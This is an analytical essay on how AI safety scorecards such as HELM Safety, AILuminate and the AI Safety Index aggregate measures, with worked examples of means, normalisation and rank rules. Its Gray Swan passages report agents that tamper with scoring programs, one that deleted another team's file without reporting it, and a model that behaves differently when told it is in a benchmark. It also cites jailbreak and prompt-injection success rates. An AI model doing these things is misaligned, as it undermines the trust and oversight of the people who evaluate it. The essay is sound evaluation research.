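|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 54.5 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba Cloud) | 56.3 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 69.3 | 0.67 |

Qwen comes first on HELM Safety and fifth on the Risk Index. Both scorecards use equal weights, so the difference comes from the choice of tests.

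The six tests in the Risk Index produce numbers between 0 and 100, and the center averages them without normalising them. But a 50 on the virology test means the model failed to refuse half the hazardous questions, while a 50 on the confidence test reflects a gap between how sure the model was and how often it was right.

The tests also differ in how widely their results vary. Among the eight models above, virology results range from 42.3 to 100, while results on deception in games range from 52.0 to 66.1. The index divides each result by six, so the virology test separates any two of these models by at most 9.6 points on the index, and the deception test by at most 2.4.

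One advantage of leaving the results unscaled is that a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are in the table. When the center introduced the index, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. We can compare that with Claude Opus 4.7's 34.8 if the tests haven't changed.

**Missing results.** Qwen has no result for attacks on agents, so its score of 56.3 is an average of five tests. Lower is better, so Qwen ranks ahead of Gemini, which averages 57.7 over all six. But on the five tests both models took, Gemini averages 55.6 and would rank ahead. Qwen would need to score below 64.5 on the missing test to keep its lead, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored that low.

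Gemini's HELM Safety score also leaves out a test. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and its published score of 0.87 is the mean of its other four results. The mean of all five is 0.70, which would move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh out of eight. BBQ questions have three options, so a model that guessed would get about a third of them right. The zero therefore suggests that the scoring program failed to read Gemini's answers, and leaving it out may be sensible, but the institute's table has no note explaining the omission.

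Another of Gemini's averages in the same report can't be right as printed. On AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, its average is 0.77. Its scores in the four main categories are all between 0.81 and 0.85, so no weighted average of them could be 0.77. Reviewers had these figures when they graded Google DeepMind, but we can't tell how much they relied on them.

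**Hidden weights in HELM Safety.** Each of the five tests counts for one fifth of the score, whether it contains 100 prompts, like SimpleSafetyTests, or 38,961, like AnthropicRedTeam. The score averages the tests, not the six kinds of risk, so the risks don't have equal weight. Violence appears in four tests and fraud in only two.

One of HELM Safety's five tests, XSTest, also penalises models for being too cautious. Its prompts include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A model that refused everything would do well on the tests with only unsafe prompts but lose marks on XSTest, so HELM Safety measures some helpfulness as well as safety. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest and a perfect 1.00 on BBQ, another of the five tests.

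Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the answers on every test except BBQ, and the benchmark uses the mean of their grades. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these judges partly because other models refused to grade some harmful answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, managed to grade only 73% of one model's answers on HarmBench, the hardest of the tests. Both judges were also among the 24 models in the original ranking, so they graded their own answers too.

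Results also depend on how hard the testers try to break a model's safeguards. In a separate comparison of nine models, an automated method altered the HarmBench prompts to get past the safeguards, and scores fell by 25.9% on average. GPT-4o mini scored below Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo on the original prompts (0.85, against 0.91 and 0.90) but well above both on the altered ones (0.77, against 0.63 and 0.60).

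Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety can't be used to designate a model as safe, because it doesn't cover every risk, or any risk in enough depth, but they think it can help people find ways in which models are unsafe. They also warned in 2024 that high scores among the top models might mean the tests had become too easy. By May 2026, three of the eight models in the table had a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests, and Stanford AIMS's database entry on the test, *SimpleSafetyTests*, marks it as saturated. If every model gets a perfect score on a test, that test adds the same amount to every average, so any differences between the averages come from the other tests.

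HELM Safety is also no longer updated with new models. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs it, stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The Future of Life Institute had retrieved HELM Safety's results the day before.

### AILuminate: unsafe answers compared with a reference system

AILuminate tests chat systems on twelve hazards, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified professional advice. According to MLCommons, it has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them private and reserved for the official test. A group of AI models checks whether each answer violates a written standard.

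Each grade applies to a particular set-up, which can include more than the model. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, for example, lists Mistral Large both with and without an extra filter on its output.

Every hazard has the same unit, the percentage of answers that are violations, so there is no need for normalisation. MLCommons grades each hazard separately and also gives an overall grade. The grades compare a system with a reference built from the two safest small, openly available models that MLCommons tested:

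| Grade | Violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

The AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades and then averages the grades. AILuminate counts violations and assigns a grade only at the end, which avoids deciding how many points a "Good" is worth. Violation rates are also on a ratio scale, so "more than three times the reference" is meaningful for answers on the AILuminate test.

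The method still contains a judgement about how much each hazard matters. If the overall grade comes from all the answers pooled, a violation counts the same whether the answer helps someone build a weapon or gives careless financial advice.

Pooling also allows compensation, where low violation rates on some hazards offset a high rate on another. Suppose that the reference system breaks the standard in 2% of its answers on every hazard, and that the hazards have equal numbers of prompts. A system that breaks it in 10% of its answers on suicide and self-harm, and in none elsewhere, would have an overall violation rate of 0.83%. Its overall grade would be "Very Good", but its grade for suicide and self-harm would be "Poor".

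With the same 2% reference rate, systems with violation rates of 1.1% and 2.9% would both be "Good", although the second gives unsafe answers more than twice as often. A system's grade can also change when only the reference rate changes. If better small models brought that rate down from 2% to 1%, a system at 0.8% would fall from "Very Good" to "Good". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, so the other grades alone can't show whether AI systems are becoming safer.

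MLCommons intends the benchmark to help developers, purchasers, policymakers and standards bodies. It warns of "significant uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, errors by the AI evaluators and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. It says a good grade means that a system presents no more risk than the reference, not that it is free of risk. The test uses single artificial prompts, so it can't detect harm that develops over a long conversation. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells users not to rely on the benchmark alone.

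### SaferAI: ratings of companies' published plans

SaferAI rates what companies have promised in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they will identify and control severe risks. Its ratings, which it updated in July 2026, group the indicators under four headings:

- **Risk identification:** whether the company looks for risks systematically, for example through expert attacks on its own models
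- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds
- **Risk treatment:** whether it plans safeguards and keeps monitoring them
- **Risk governance:** whether it assigns responsibility and has independent oversight

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the "safety frameworks" domain of its AI Safety Index, but its own reviewers assign the grades. High ratings from both organisations are therefore weaker confirmation of a framework's quality than two separate investigations would provide. SaferAI rates only a company's published plan, which counts for one sixth of the company's score on the Index.

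*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks, giving each a percentage on every criterion. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, because it documents a similar role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the other eight scored 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on the criterion of involving internal auditors.

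Here, 75% is a judgement of how fully a document meets a criterion, whereas an AILuminate percentage is a count of answers. Anthropic's description is better than Microsoft's, but nothing in the documents shows that it is three times as good.

The paper summarises the results for this criterion with the median, which is 0%. The median is a safe choice for ordinal data because it would still be 0% if the evaluators had scored a passing mention at 10% or 40% instead of 25%, whereas the mean of 12.5% would change.

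### Do the scorecards warn readers about gaps between scores?

| Scorecard | What it rates | Domains | How it combines them | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies | Six, from risk assessment to information sharing | Averages grade points; domains have equal weight, and reviewers choose the weights within them | Score from 0 to 4.3, letter grade and rank |
| Risk Index | Models | Six tests of risky behaviour | Averages the results without rescaling; tests have equal weight | Score from 0 to 100 and rank |
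| HELM Safety | Models | Five tests covering six kinds of risk | Averages results between 0 and 1; tests have equal weight | Score from 0 to 1 and rank |
| AILuminate | Chat systems | Twelve hazards | Compares the percentage of violations with a reference system's | One of five grades, overall and for each hazard |
| SaferAI's ratings | Companies' safety frameworks | Four parts of risk management | Groups indicators under the four headings | Ranking of companies |

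The deprivation reports warn users against comparing the sizes of scores and recommend ranks instead. The Future of Life Institute gives no similar advice in its list of limitations, although it publishes scores to two decimal places and assigns grade points by convention. The Center for AI Safety also gave no such warning when it introduced the Risk Index, and it named the model with the lowest average as the safest.

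Kaiyom and colleagues warn that HELM Safety may no longer separate the best models well, which is a reason not to read much into Qwen's lead of 0.01 over GPT-5.5. But readers can't learn from this warning whether the 0.10 gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 is as important as the 0.13 gap between DeepSeek and Mistral.

Of these organisations, MLCommons gives the clearest warning about uncertainty, and its five broad grades keep readers from reading too much into tiny differences. Its grades are also the only ones that show how large a difference is. A "Poor" means that a system gave more than three times as many unsafe answers as the reference. By contrast, Alibaba Cloud's D- for governance and Z.ai's F differ by 0.7 points on a scale borrowed from American schools.

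## When is an average of different safety measures meaningful?

An average of several domains gives a meaningful ranking only if the ranking stays the same under every permissible change of the domains' scales. Temperatures show how an average can fail this test. The economists Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, ask whether Berlin and New York were warmer on average on 15 May or on 1 June:

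| | Berlin | New York | Average of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 20 °C | 81.5 °F | 50.75 |
| 1 June | 30 °C | 64.4 °F | 47.2 |

May seems warmer. But if we convert New York's temperatures to Celsius (27.5 and 18), the averages for May and June become 23.75 and 24, so June is warmer. This mistake is easy to spot and fix. An average of attack rates and honesty grades also mixes units, but no formula converts one into the other.

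To state the test exactly, let x and y be two models' lists of domain results, I the rule that turns a list into a composite score, and Φ a permissible change to the scales of the domains. The ranking is meaningful if

I(x) ≥ I(y) exactly when I(Φ(x)) ≥ I(Φ(y))

for every x, every y and every permissible Φ. This covers only the order of the composite scores.

### Which averages pass the test?

Ebert and Welsch (2004) worked out which averages are meaningful for which kinds of scale in *Meaningful environmental indices*. Welsch restates the results in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* and illustrates them with Dutch pollution figures. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 thousand tonnes. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have fallen.

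But a tonne of phosphorus over-fertilises water and soil about as much as ten tonnes of nitrogen, so we could equally write the phosphorus figures as 3,060 and 3,100 thousand tonnes of nitrogen. The mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, falls in both versions. It falls from 253.5 to 249.0 when the phosphorus figures are in tonnes of phosphorus, and from 801.6 to 787.4 when they are in tonnes of nitrogen.

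The arithmetic mean compares systems by the differences between their results in each domain. Adding a constant to every system's result in one domain doesn't change those differences, so each domain can have its own zero. Multiplying the results in one domain by ten makes its differences ten times as large, which can change which system has the higher mean, so the domains need a shared unit. The geometric mean compares systems by the ratios between their results. Multiplying a domain's results by ten doesn't change these ratios, but adding a constant does, so each domain can have its own unit but needs a zero that isn't arbitrary.

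Welsch's results assume that the ranking responds continuously to the data and never marks a model down for improving:

| Scales of the domains | Averages that give a meaningful ranking |
|---|---|
| Interval, each with its own zero and unit | None |
| Interval, with separate zeros and a shared unit | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Ratio, each with its own unit | Weighted geometric mean, if all values are above zero |
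| Ratio, with a shared unit | Arithmetic, geometric and many others |
| One interval and one ratio, with separate units | None |

Where the table has "None", the only meaningful ranking follows a single domain and ignores the rest. Ebert and Welsch call this kind of ranking dictatorial. Suppose both domains use interval scales, and one model is ahead on the first domain and behind on the second. By shifting and stretching each scale separately, we can make its lead and its deficit any size we like. A meaningful ranking must stay the same in all these cases, so the same domain must always decide the order. Calling every such pair a tie doesn't work either, because two models could then both tie with a third even though one of them dominates the other.

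The problem is worse with ordinal scales, which permit all of these changes and many more. If each domain has its own ordinal scale, an evaluator can still report dominance, which depends only on order. The evaluator could also rank the domains by importance and use each one only to break ties in those above it, but then the slightest lead in the top domain would outweigh any deficit elsewhere.

The invented table for Ash, Birch and Cedar combined a fitted ability score (interval), an attack rate (ratio) and a letter grade (ordinal). No average of those three columns passes the test. Welsch criticizes water-quality indices that combine temperature with pollutant loads for the same reason.

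### The geometric mean in AI evaluation

The arithmetic mean is still the default for combining benchmark scores in AI. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) gives GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three sets of language tasks, as examples, and notes the criticism that an improvement on one task may not be comparable with an improvement on another. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated language-model leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means.

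*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the geometric mean to combine each model's energy use on seven benchmarks, for the reason Ebert and Welsch give. Doubling the number of questions in one benchmark would double every model's energy use there, but it would not change a ranking by geometric mean. Ranking by total energy gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of at least 0.985), so the choice made little difference here.

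A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on the BBQ bias test, so the geometric mean of its HELM Safety results would have been 0.

*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with one billionth and says the effect on other scores is negligible. It is, but the replacement value can determine the rank of an organisation with a zero. An organisation with two perfect results and a zero gets 0.001, below an organisation that scores 0.01 on all three measures. If the replacement were one thousandth, the first organisation would get 0.1 and rank above the second.

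### Two models and four averages

Suppose model A resists 99% of attacks and is honest in 60% of tests, while model B scores 90% and 70%. Both domains are percentages of successes, so the problem of units seems to have gone away. But the choice of average still decides which model comes first:

| Average | Model A | Model B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of success rates | 0.795 | 0.800 | B |
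| Geometric mean of success rates | 0.771 | 0.794 | B |
| Geometric mean of failure rates (lower is better) | 0.063 | 0.173 | A |
| Mean log-odds | 2.50 | 1.52 | A |

In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success rate p, A scores 4.60 on attacks and 0.41 on honesty, and B scores 2.20 on attacks and 0.85 on honesty.

B has the higher arithmetic mean because its 10-point lead on honesty is larger than A's 9-point lead on resisting attacks. B also wins when we compare ratios of success rates, because A resists 1.10 times as many attacks as B, but B is honest 1.17 times as often as A. Ratios of failure rates favor A instead, because attacks succeed ten times as often against B, while A is dishonest only 1.33 times as often as B.

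Ebert and Welsch's result supports using a geometric mean for ratio scales with separate units, but it can't settle whether to average success rates or failure rates, because both are ratio scales and switching between them is not a change of unit. The geometric mean of success rates falls sharply when one domain is weak, while the geometric mean of failure rates improves sharply when one domain is nearly perfect, which is why A can score well despite being dishonest in 40% of tests. The mean log-odds combines the two, since it equals the logarithm of the geometric mean of success rates minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of failure rates.

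The arithmetic mean also has odd consequences here. A could match B's average by gaining one point on either measure, whether by stopping the last 1% of attacks, which would make it perfectly robust on this test, or by raising its honesty from 60% to 61%.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on measuring computer performance, argues that the choice of mean should depend on the property we want to measure. It suggests calling a geometric mean a "score" when it doesn't estimate an expected value. If we want to know which computer finishes a set of jobs first, we need the arithmetic mean, because it is proportional to the total time. By the same reasoning, if each model faces 100 attacks and 100 honesty tests, and every failure does the same damage, we should count failures. Model A has 41 and model B has 40, so B is slightly safer. If some failures do more damage than others, the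 count no longer measures total damage.

Even the percentages depend on a convention about how many attempts attackers get. The 99% and 90% are for a single attempt. If the evaluator gives attackers two independent attempts and counts a model as robust only if it resists both, A's rate falls to 98% and B's to 81%. The arithmetic means are then 0.790 and 0.755, so A comes first. The models haven't changed, and both tests are reasonable.

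### Scaling to the best and worst models

Min-max normalisation seems to avoid the problem of units. Whether we measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the coldest place gets 0, the hottest gets 1, and the others get the same fractions in between. An average of min-max scores therefore passes the test as long as the pool of models is fixed. This doesn't contradict Ebert and Welsch, because they assume that the comparison between two items depends only on those two, while under min-max it depends on the whole pool.

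With only A and B in the pool, each is best in one domain and worst in the other, so they tie at 0.50. Now add either model C, which resists 50% of attacks and is honest in 65% of tests, or model D, with 95% and 20%:

| Pool | A | B | Third model | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | Tie |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.25 | B |
| A, B and D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.28 | A |

C's poor robustness to attacks widens the range of scores in that domain from 9 points to 49, so A's lead over B there shrinks from 1 to 0.18, while B's lead on honesty stays at 1. D has the opposite effect because it widens the range for honesty.

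The third model comes last both times, but which of the other two comes first depends on it. B dominates C, and A dominates D, so a developer could improve its position by entering a second model that is worse than its first in every domain. If both C and D were in the pool and the evaluator later dropped D, A's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.50.

Welsch considers such scores unsuitable for comparisons over time, because the minimum and maximum can change whenever new data arrive. Standardising has the same weakness, since the mean and standard deviation change too. Fixed reference points solve this. Welsch cites an air pollution index that sets its limits at 50% and 500% of the US air-quality standards.

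But someone has to choose the reference points. If 0% and 100% are the limits in both domains, B leads A by 0.80 to 0.795, as before. Suppose the evaluator instead sets the zero points at resisting 80% of attacks and being honest 50% of the time, because they decide a model deserves no credit below those levels. A then scores 0.575 and B 0.45. Both sets of limits keep the scores stable as new models arrive, but the choice between them changes which model is rated safer.

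### Letter grades as numbers

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index shows how much information a letter can hide. On the published letters, Alibaba Cloud dominates Z.ai and would lead it by 0.68 to 0.57, yet Z.ai leads by 0.88 to 0.87 on the unrounded scores. With rounding down, these invented averages would produce exactly the published letters and scores:

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
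| Risk assessment | 0.60 (F) | 0.30 (F) |
| Current harms | 1.90 (C-) | 1.80 (C-) |
| Safety frameworks | 0.90 (D-) | 0.80 (D-) |
| Existential safety | 0.35 (F) | 0.32 (F) |
| Governance | 0.40 (F) | 0.90 (D-) |
| Information sharing | 1.13 (D) | 1.10 (D) |
| **Mean** | **0.88** | **0.87** |

Alibaba Cloud gets a better letter grade than Z.ai in governance. Z.ai scores higher in the other five domains, but in each of them both companies get the same letter. Scores with the same letter can differ most within an F, which covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, while a D- covers only 0.3 points. If two reviewers gave a company a D- and a third gave it an F, its average would be 0.47, and it would get the same F as a company that all three had failed.

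We can work out roughly how high the scores behind Z.ai's three Fs must be. Its six domain scores add up to about 5.28, but its letter grades are worth only 3.4 points, so rounding removes about 1.88 points. The C-, the D- and the D can account for at most 0.9 of that. The other 0.98 or so must come from the Fs, so those three scores average at least about a third of a point.

The choice of grade points has a limited effect on the rest of the index. Nine companies make 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one company dominates the other on the published letter grades, so no choice of points or weights can reverse their order. The other five pairs are Meta with Z.ai and with Alibaba Cloud, and xAI with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

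Those five also have a clear order if we assume that a letter means the same in every domain and that the domains count equally. We can then sort each company's six letters from worst to best and compare them position by position. For xAI the list is F, F, F, D-, D, D, and for DeepSeek it is F, F, F, F, D-, D-, so xAI scores higher under any point system that gives more points for better grades. Doing this for all nine companies gives the published ranking, except that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai swap places. So even ordinal grades can rank all the companies if they share a common scale and the companies are far enough apart.

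This result holds only for the rounded letters. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads that domain, so Anthropic does not dominate OpenAI on the unrounded scores. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate those scores with different grade points. The size of every gap, such as Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI, still depends on the grade points.

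### What does "five times as often" mean?

Failure rates support stronger claims than letter grades, but only about the test that produced them. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

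Fable therefore cheated about five times as often as Astra on this test. This ratio is meaningful because failure rates are on a ratio scale, but it is imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same 4.1% rate as Fable. If Fable's interval is similar, its true rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10 times Astra's measured rate of 0.8%, and the uncertainty in Astra's rate widens that range further.

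It doesn't follow that Fable is five times less safe. As with the attacks on Ash and Birch, the ratio depends on what is counted, and counting runs without cheating gives a ratio of only 1.03 (99.2% against 95.9%). The cheating rate also doesn't measure how much damage agents do. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and didn't report it. That run counts the same as one in which an agent takes a harmless shortcut.

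Other tests of cheating give different ratios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie on Gray Swan's test. In one scenario designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. peralice calls this work "very tentative", but if one sentence can change a rate fivefold, a ratio of five between two models is hard to generalise.

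The ratios also differ from domain to domain. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.8% | 8.0% | 10 |
| Chemical misuse | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.1 |
| Biological misuse | 2.9% | 6.2% | 2.1 |

Astra dominates Neon on these three tests, so any average that improves whenever a single result improves ranks Astra first. But Neon's mean failure rate is 3.9 times Astra's if the mean is arithmetic and 4.4 times if it is geometric. Neither ratio measures how many times safer Astra is, because the tests have no common unit of safety.

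The number of attempts affects ratios too. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports Gray Swan's results for attacks that hide malicious instructions in ordinary content. Over 15 different attacks, the chance of hijacking the model was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, a ratio of 41. If these figures are the chance that at least one of 15 equally effective, independent attacks succeeds, the rates for a single attack are about 17% and 0.16%, and the ratio is about 110.

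### Expected harm as a common unit

Someone who wants to add up safety scores could reasonably reply that the sum is legitimate if every domain is measured in the same unit. Environmental scientists already do this for some problems. Welsch notes that they use each greenhouse gas's known effect on warming to convert the gases into a common unit, and can then say whether the total pressure on the climate has risen.

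For AI safety, the natural candidate is expected harm:

expected harm = sum over domains of (number of situations × failure rate × average harm per failure)

Suppose that in a year of use, models A and B would each face 1,000 attacks and 100,000 questions on which they could mislead someone. If a successful attack costs $5,000 on average and a dishonest answer costs $10, the expected harm is $450,000 for A and $800,000 for B, so A is safer. If a successful attack costs only $500, the expected harm is $405,000 for A and $350,000 for B, so B is safer.

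A domain's stakes are the number of situations multiplied by the harm per failure. A fails 9 percentage points less often on attacks and 10 points more often on honesty, so A is safer if the stakes for attacks are more than 1.11 times the stakes for honesty. An equally weighted arithmetic mean of failure rates gives the same ranking as expected harm only if the stakes are equal in every domain. People who use equal weights in a safety scorecard are therefore assuming equal stakes, even if nobody has estimated the harm.

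To make an estimate, the evaluator would need failure rates for real use and the frequency of each kind of situation. Test results may not be enough to establish the failure rates, since Fable changed its behaviour when told about a benchmark. Developers could estimate the frequencies from their usage records, but outsiders mostly can't.

Third, the evaluator would need the average harm per failure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. These are unverified public reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the shares may not represent failures in general. But they suggest that some failures do much more harm than others.

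The ratings are also ordinal, so they have the same problem as letter grades. Severe incidents account for 62% of the total harm if we value negligible, minor, significant and severe incidents at 0, 1, 10 and 100, but 27% if we value them at 0, 1, 3 and 10. To choose between these scales, somebody would have to estimate actual losses.

Fourth, the evaluator would have to compare different kinds of harm, such as a stolen password, a false medical claim and a death. Money is one possible unit, and Welsch describes sustainability indices that use it. The weights in such an index have a clear meaning, but Welsch warns that they are hard to determine in practice. People also disagree about the weights for moral reasons, and better data would not resolve those disagreements.

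Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". These ratings may accurately reflect the evidence, but they are ordinal, so they can't be added together.

Rare catastrophes are especially difficult to include in an average. If a model passes a test 1,000 times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. The difference between 0 and 0.3% hardly matters if a failure wastes an hour of someone's time, but it could outweigh everything else in the sum if a failure could kill thousands of people.

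Company scores add another complication, because a whistleblowing policy has no failure rate. If it reduces harm, it does so by making other failures less likely or easier to catch. To include it in the sum, the evaluator would have to estimate its effect on those failures. Adding the domains also ignores how failures interact. For example, a successful attack may do more damage if the model then lies about it.

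Ranking two models doesn't require a full estimate. For A and B, the evaluator only needs to know whether the ratio of stakes is above 1.11. If plausible estimates run from 5 to 500, A is safer under all of them, despite the hundredfold spread. If they run from 0.2 to 20, the evaluator can't tell which model is safer.

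## Does combining ranks instead of scores avoid the problem?

If robustness and honesty have no common unit, an evaluator can discard the scores and keep only the order of the models in each domain. That order stays the same if the evaluator assigns different numbers to letter grades or moves the zero of an ability scale. For a fixed pool of models, any rule that uses only these ranks therefore gives a meaningful result, unlike any average of grades, ability scores and attack rates. But the evaluator still has to choose a rule for combining the ranks, and common rules can rank different models first.

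### Average rank, pairwise majority and Kemeny

Suppose an evaluator ranks three invented models in five domains:

| Domain | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
| Misuse | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
| Privacy | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
| Honesty | Fir | Hazel | Elm |
| Bias | Fir | Hazel | Elm |

The simplest rule averages each model's ranks. Fir's average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6, Elm's is 1.8 and Hazel's is 2.6, so Fir comes first. The Borda count awards a model one point for each rival it beats in each domain, and it gives the same order. The mean win rate, which several AI leaderboards use, also gives this order.

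Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks the one that is ahead in more domains higher. Elm beats both Fir and Hazel by three domains to two, and Fir beats Hazel in all five, so the order is Elm, Fir, Hazel.

The Kemeny rule selects the overall ranking with the fewest disagreements with the domain rankings. A disagreement is counted each time a domain puts a pair of models in the opposite order from the overall ranking. "Elm, Fir, Hazel" has four disagreements, because honesty and bias each put Elm below both of the others. "Fir, Elm, Hazel" has five, and the other four orders have at least six. Kemeny therefore gives the same ranking as pairwise majority here.

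A model that beats each of the others in a majority of domains always comes first in the Kemeny ranking, as *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) explains. Under a standard model of noise, the Kemeny ranking is also the most likely true ranking if each domain's order is an independent, noisy copy of the true one. That assumption suits five reviewers judging the same quality better than five domains measuring different qualities. Computing the ranking can be impractical for long lists, even with only four rankings to combine, according to *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026). But nine companies have only 362,880 possible orders, so a computer can check them all.

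AI researchers have tried many rules of this kind. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight for combining benchmark results, and *Metritocracy* (2025) describes earlier work that used the Borda count to approximate the Kemeny rule.

Fir's first place on average rank depends on Hazel being included. Hazel beats Elm on honesty and bias, which pushes Elm from second to third in both. Without Hazel, Elm's average is 1.4 and Fir's is 1.6, so Elm comes first. Fir's developer could therefore take first place by entering Hazel, a model that is worse than Fir in every domain. Min-max normalisation has the same weakness.

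This is a rank reversal, and researchers have argued about it for decades. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces the debate to 1983, when Belton and Gear found reversals in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method for choosing between options on several criteria. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) uses an example much like the one above to argue against comparing AI systems by average rank.

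A defender of average rank could reply that Hazel is evidence of the size of Fir's lead over Elm on honesty, since the lead is probably wider if another model fits between them than if none does. But the number of models between them also depends on which models happen to be in the table, so there can be none in a wide gap and several in a narrow one.

Pairwise majority avoids rank reversal because each comparison uses only two models. Its weakness is that the comparisons may not add up to a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found this result for three models answering questions on formal logic:

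| Place | Accuracy | Response time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The other two rules don't pick a winner here either, since all three models have an average rank of 2 and three different orders tie under Kemeny. A buyer who compares two of these models and then compares the winner with the third will end up with whichever model they left until last.

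### Arrow's theorem with domains as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that every rule for combining rankings has some fault of this sort. Arrow was writing about people's preferences. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. With safety domains as the voters, the conditions are these:

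| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain ("domain" in the mathematical sense of permitted inputs) | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is ahead in every safety domain is ahead overall |
| Non-dictatorship | No single safety domain decides every pair in which it puts one model ahead |
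| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two models depends only on how each safety domain orders those two |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three models. Average rank and Kemeny violate independence, and pairwise majority violates social ordering. Ranking models by honesty alone meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

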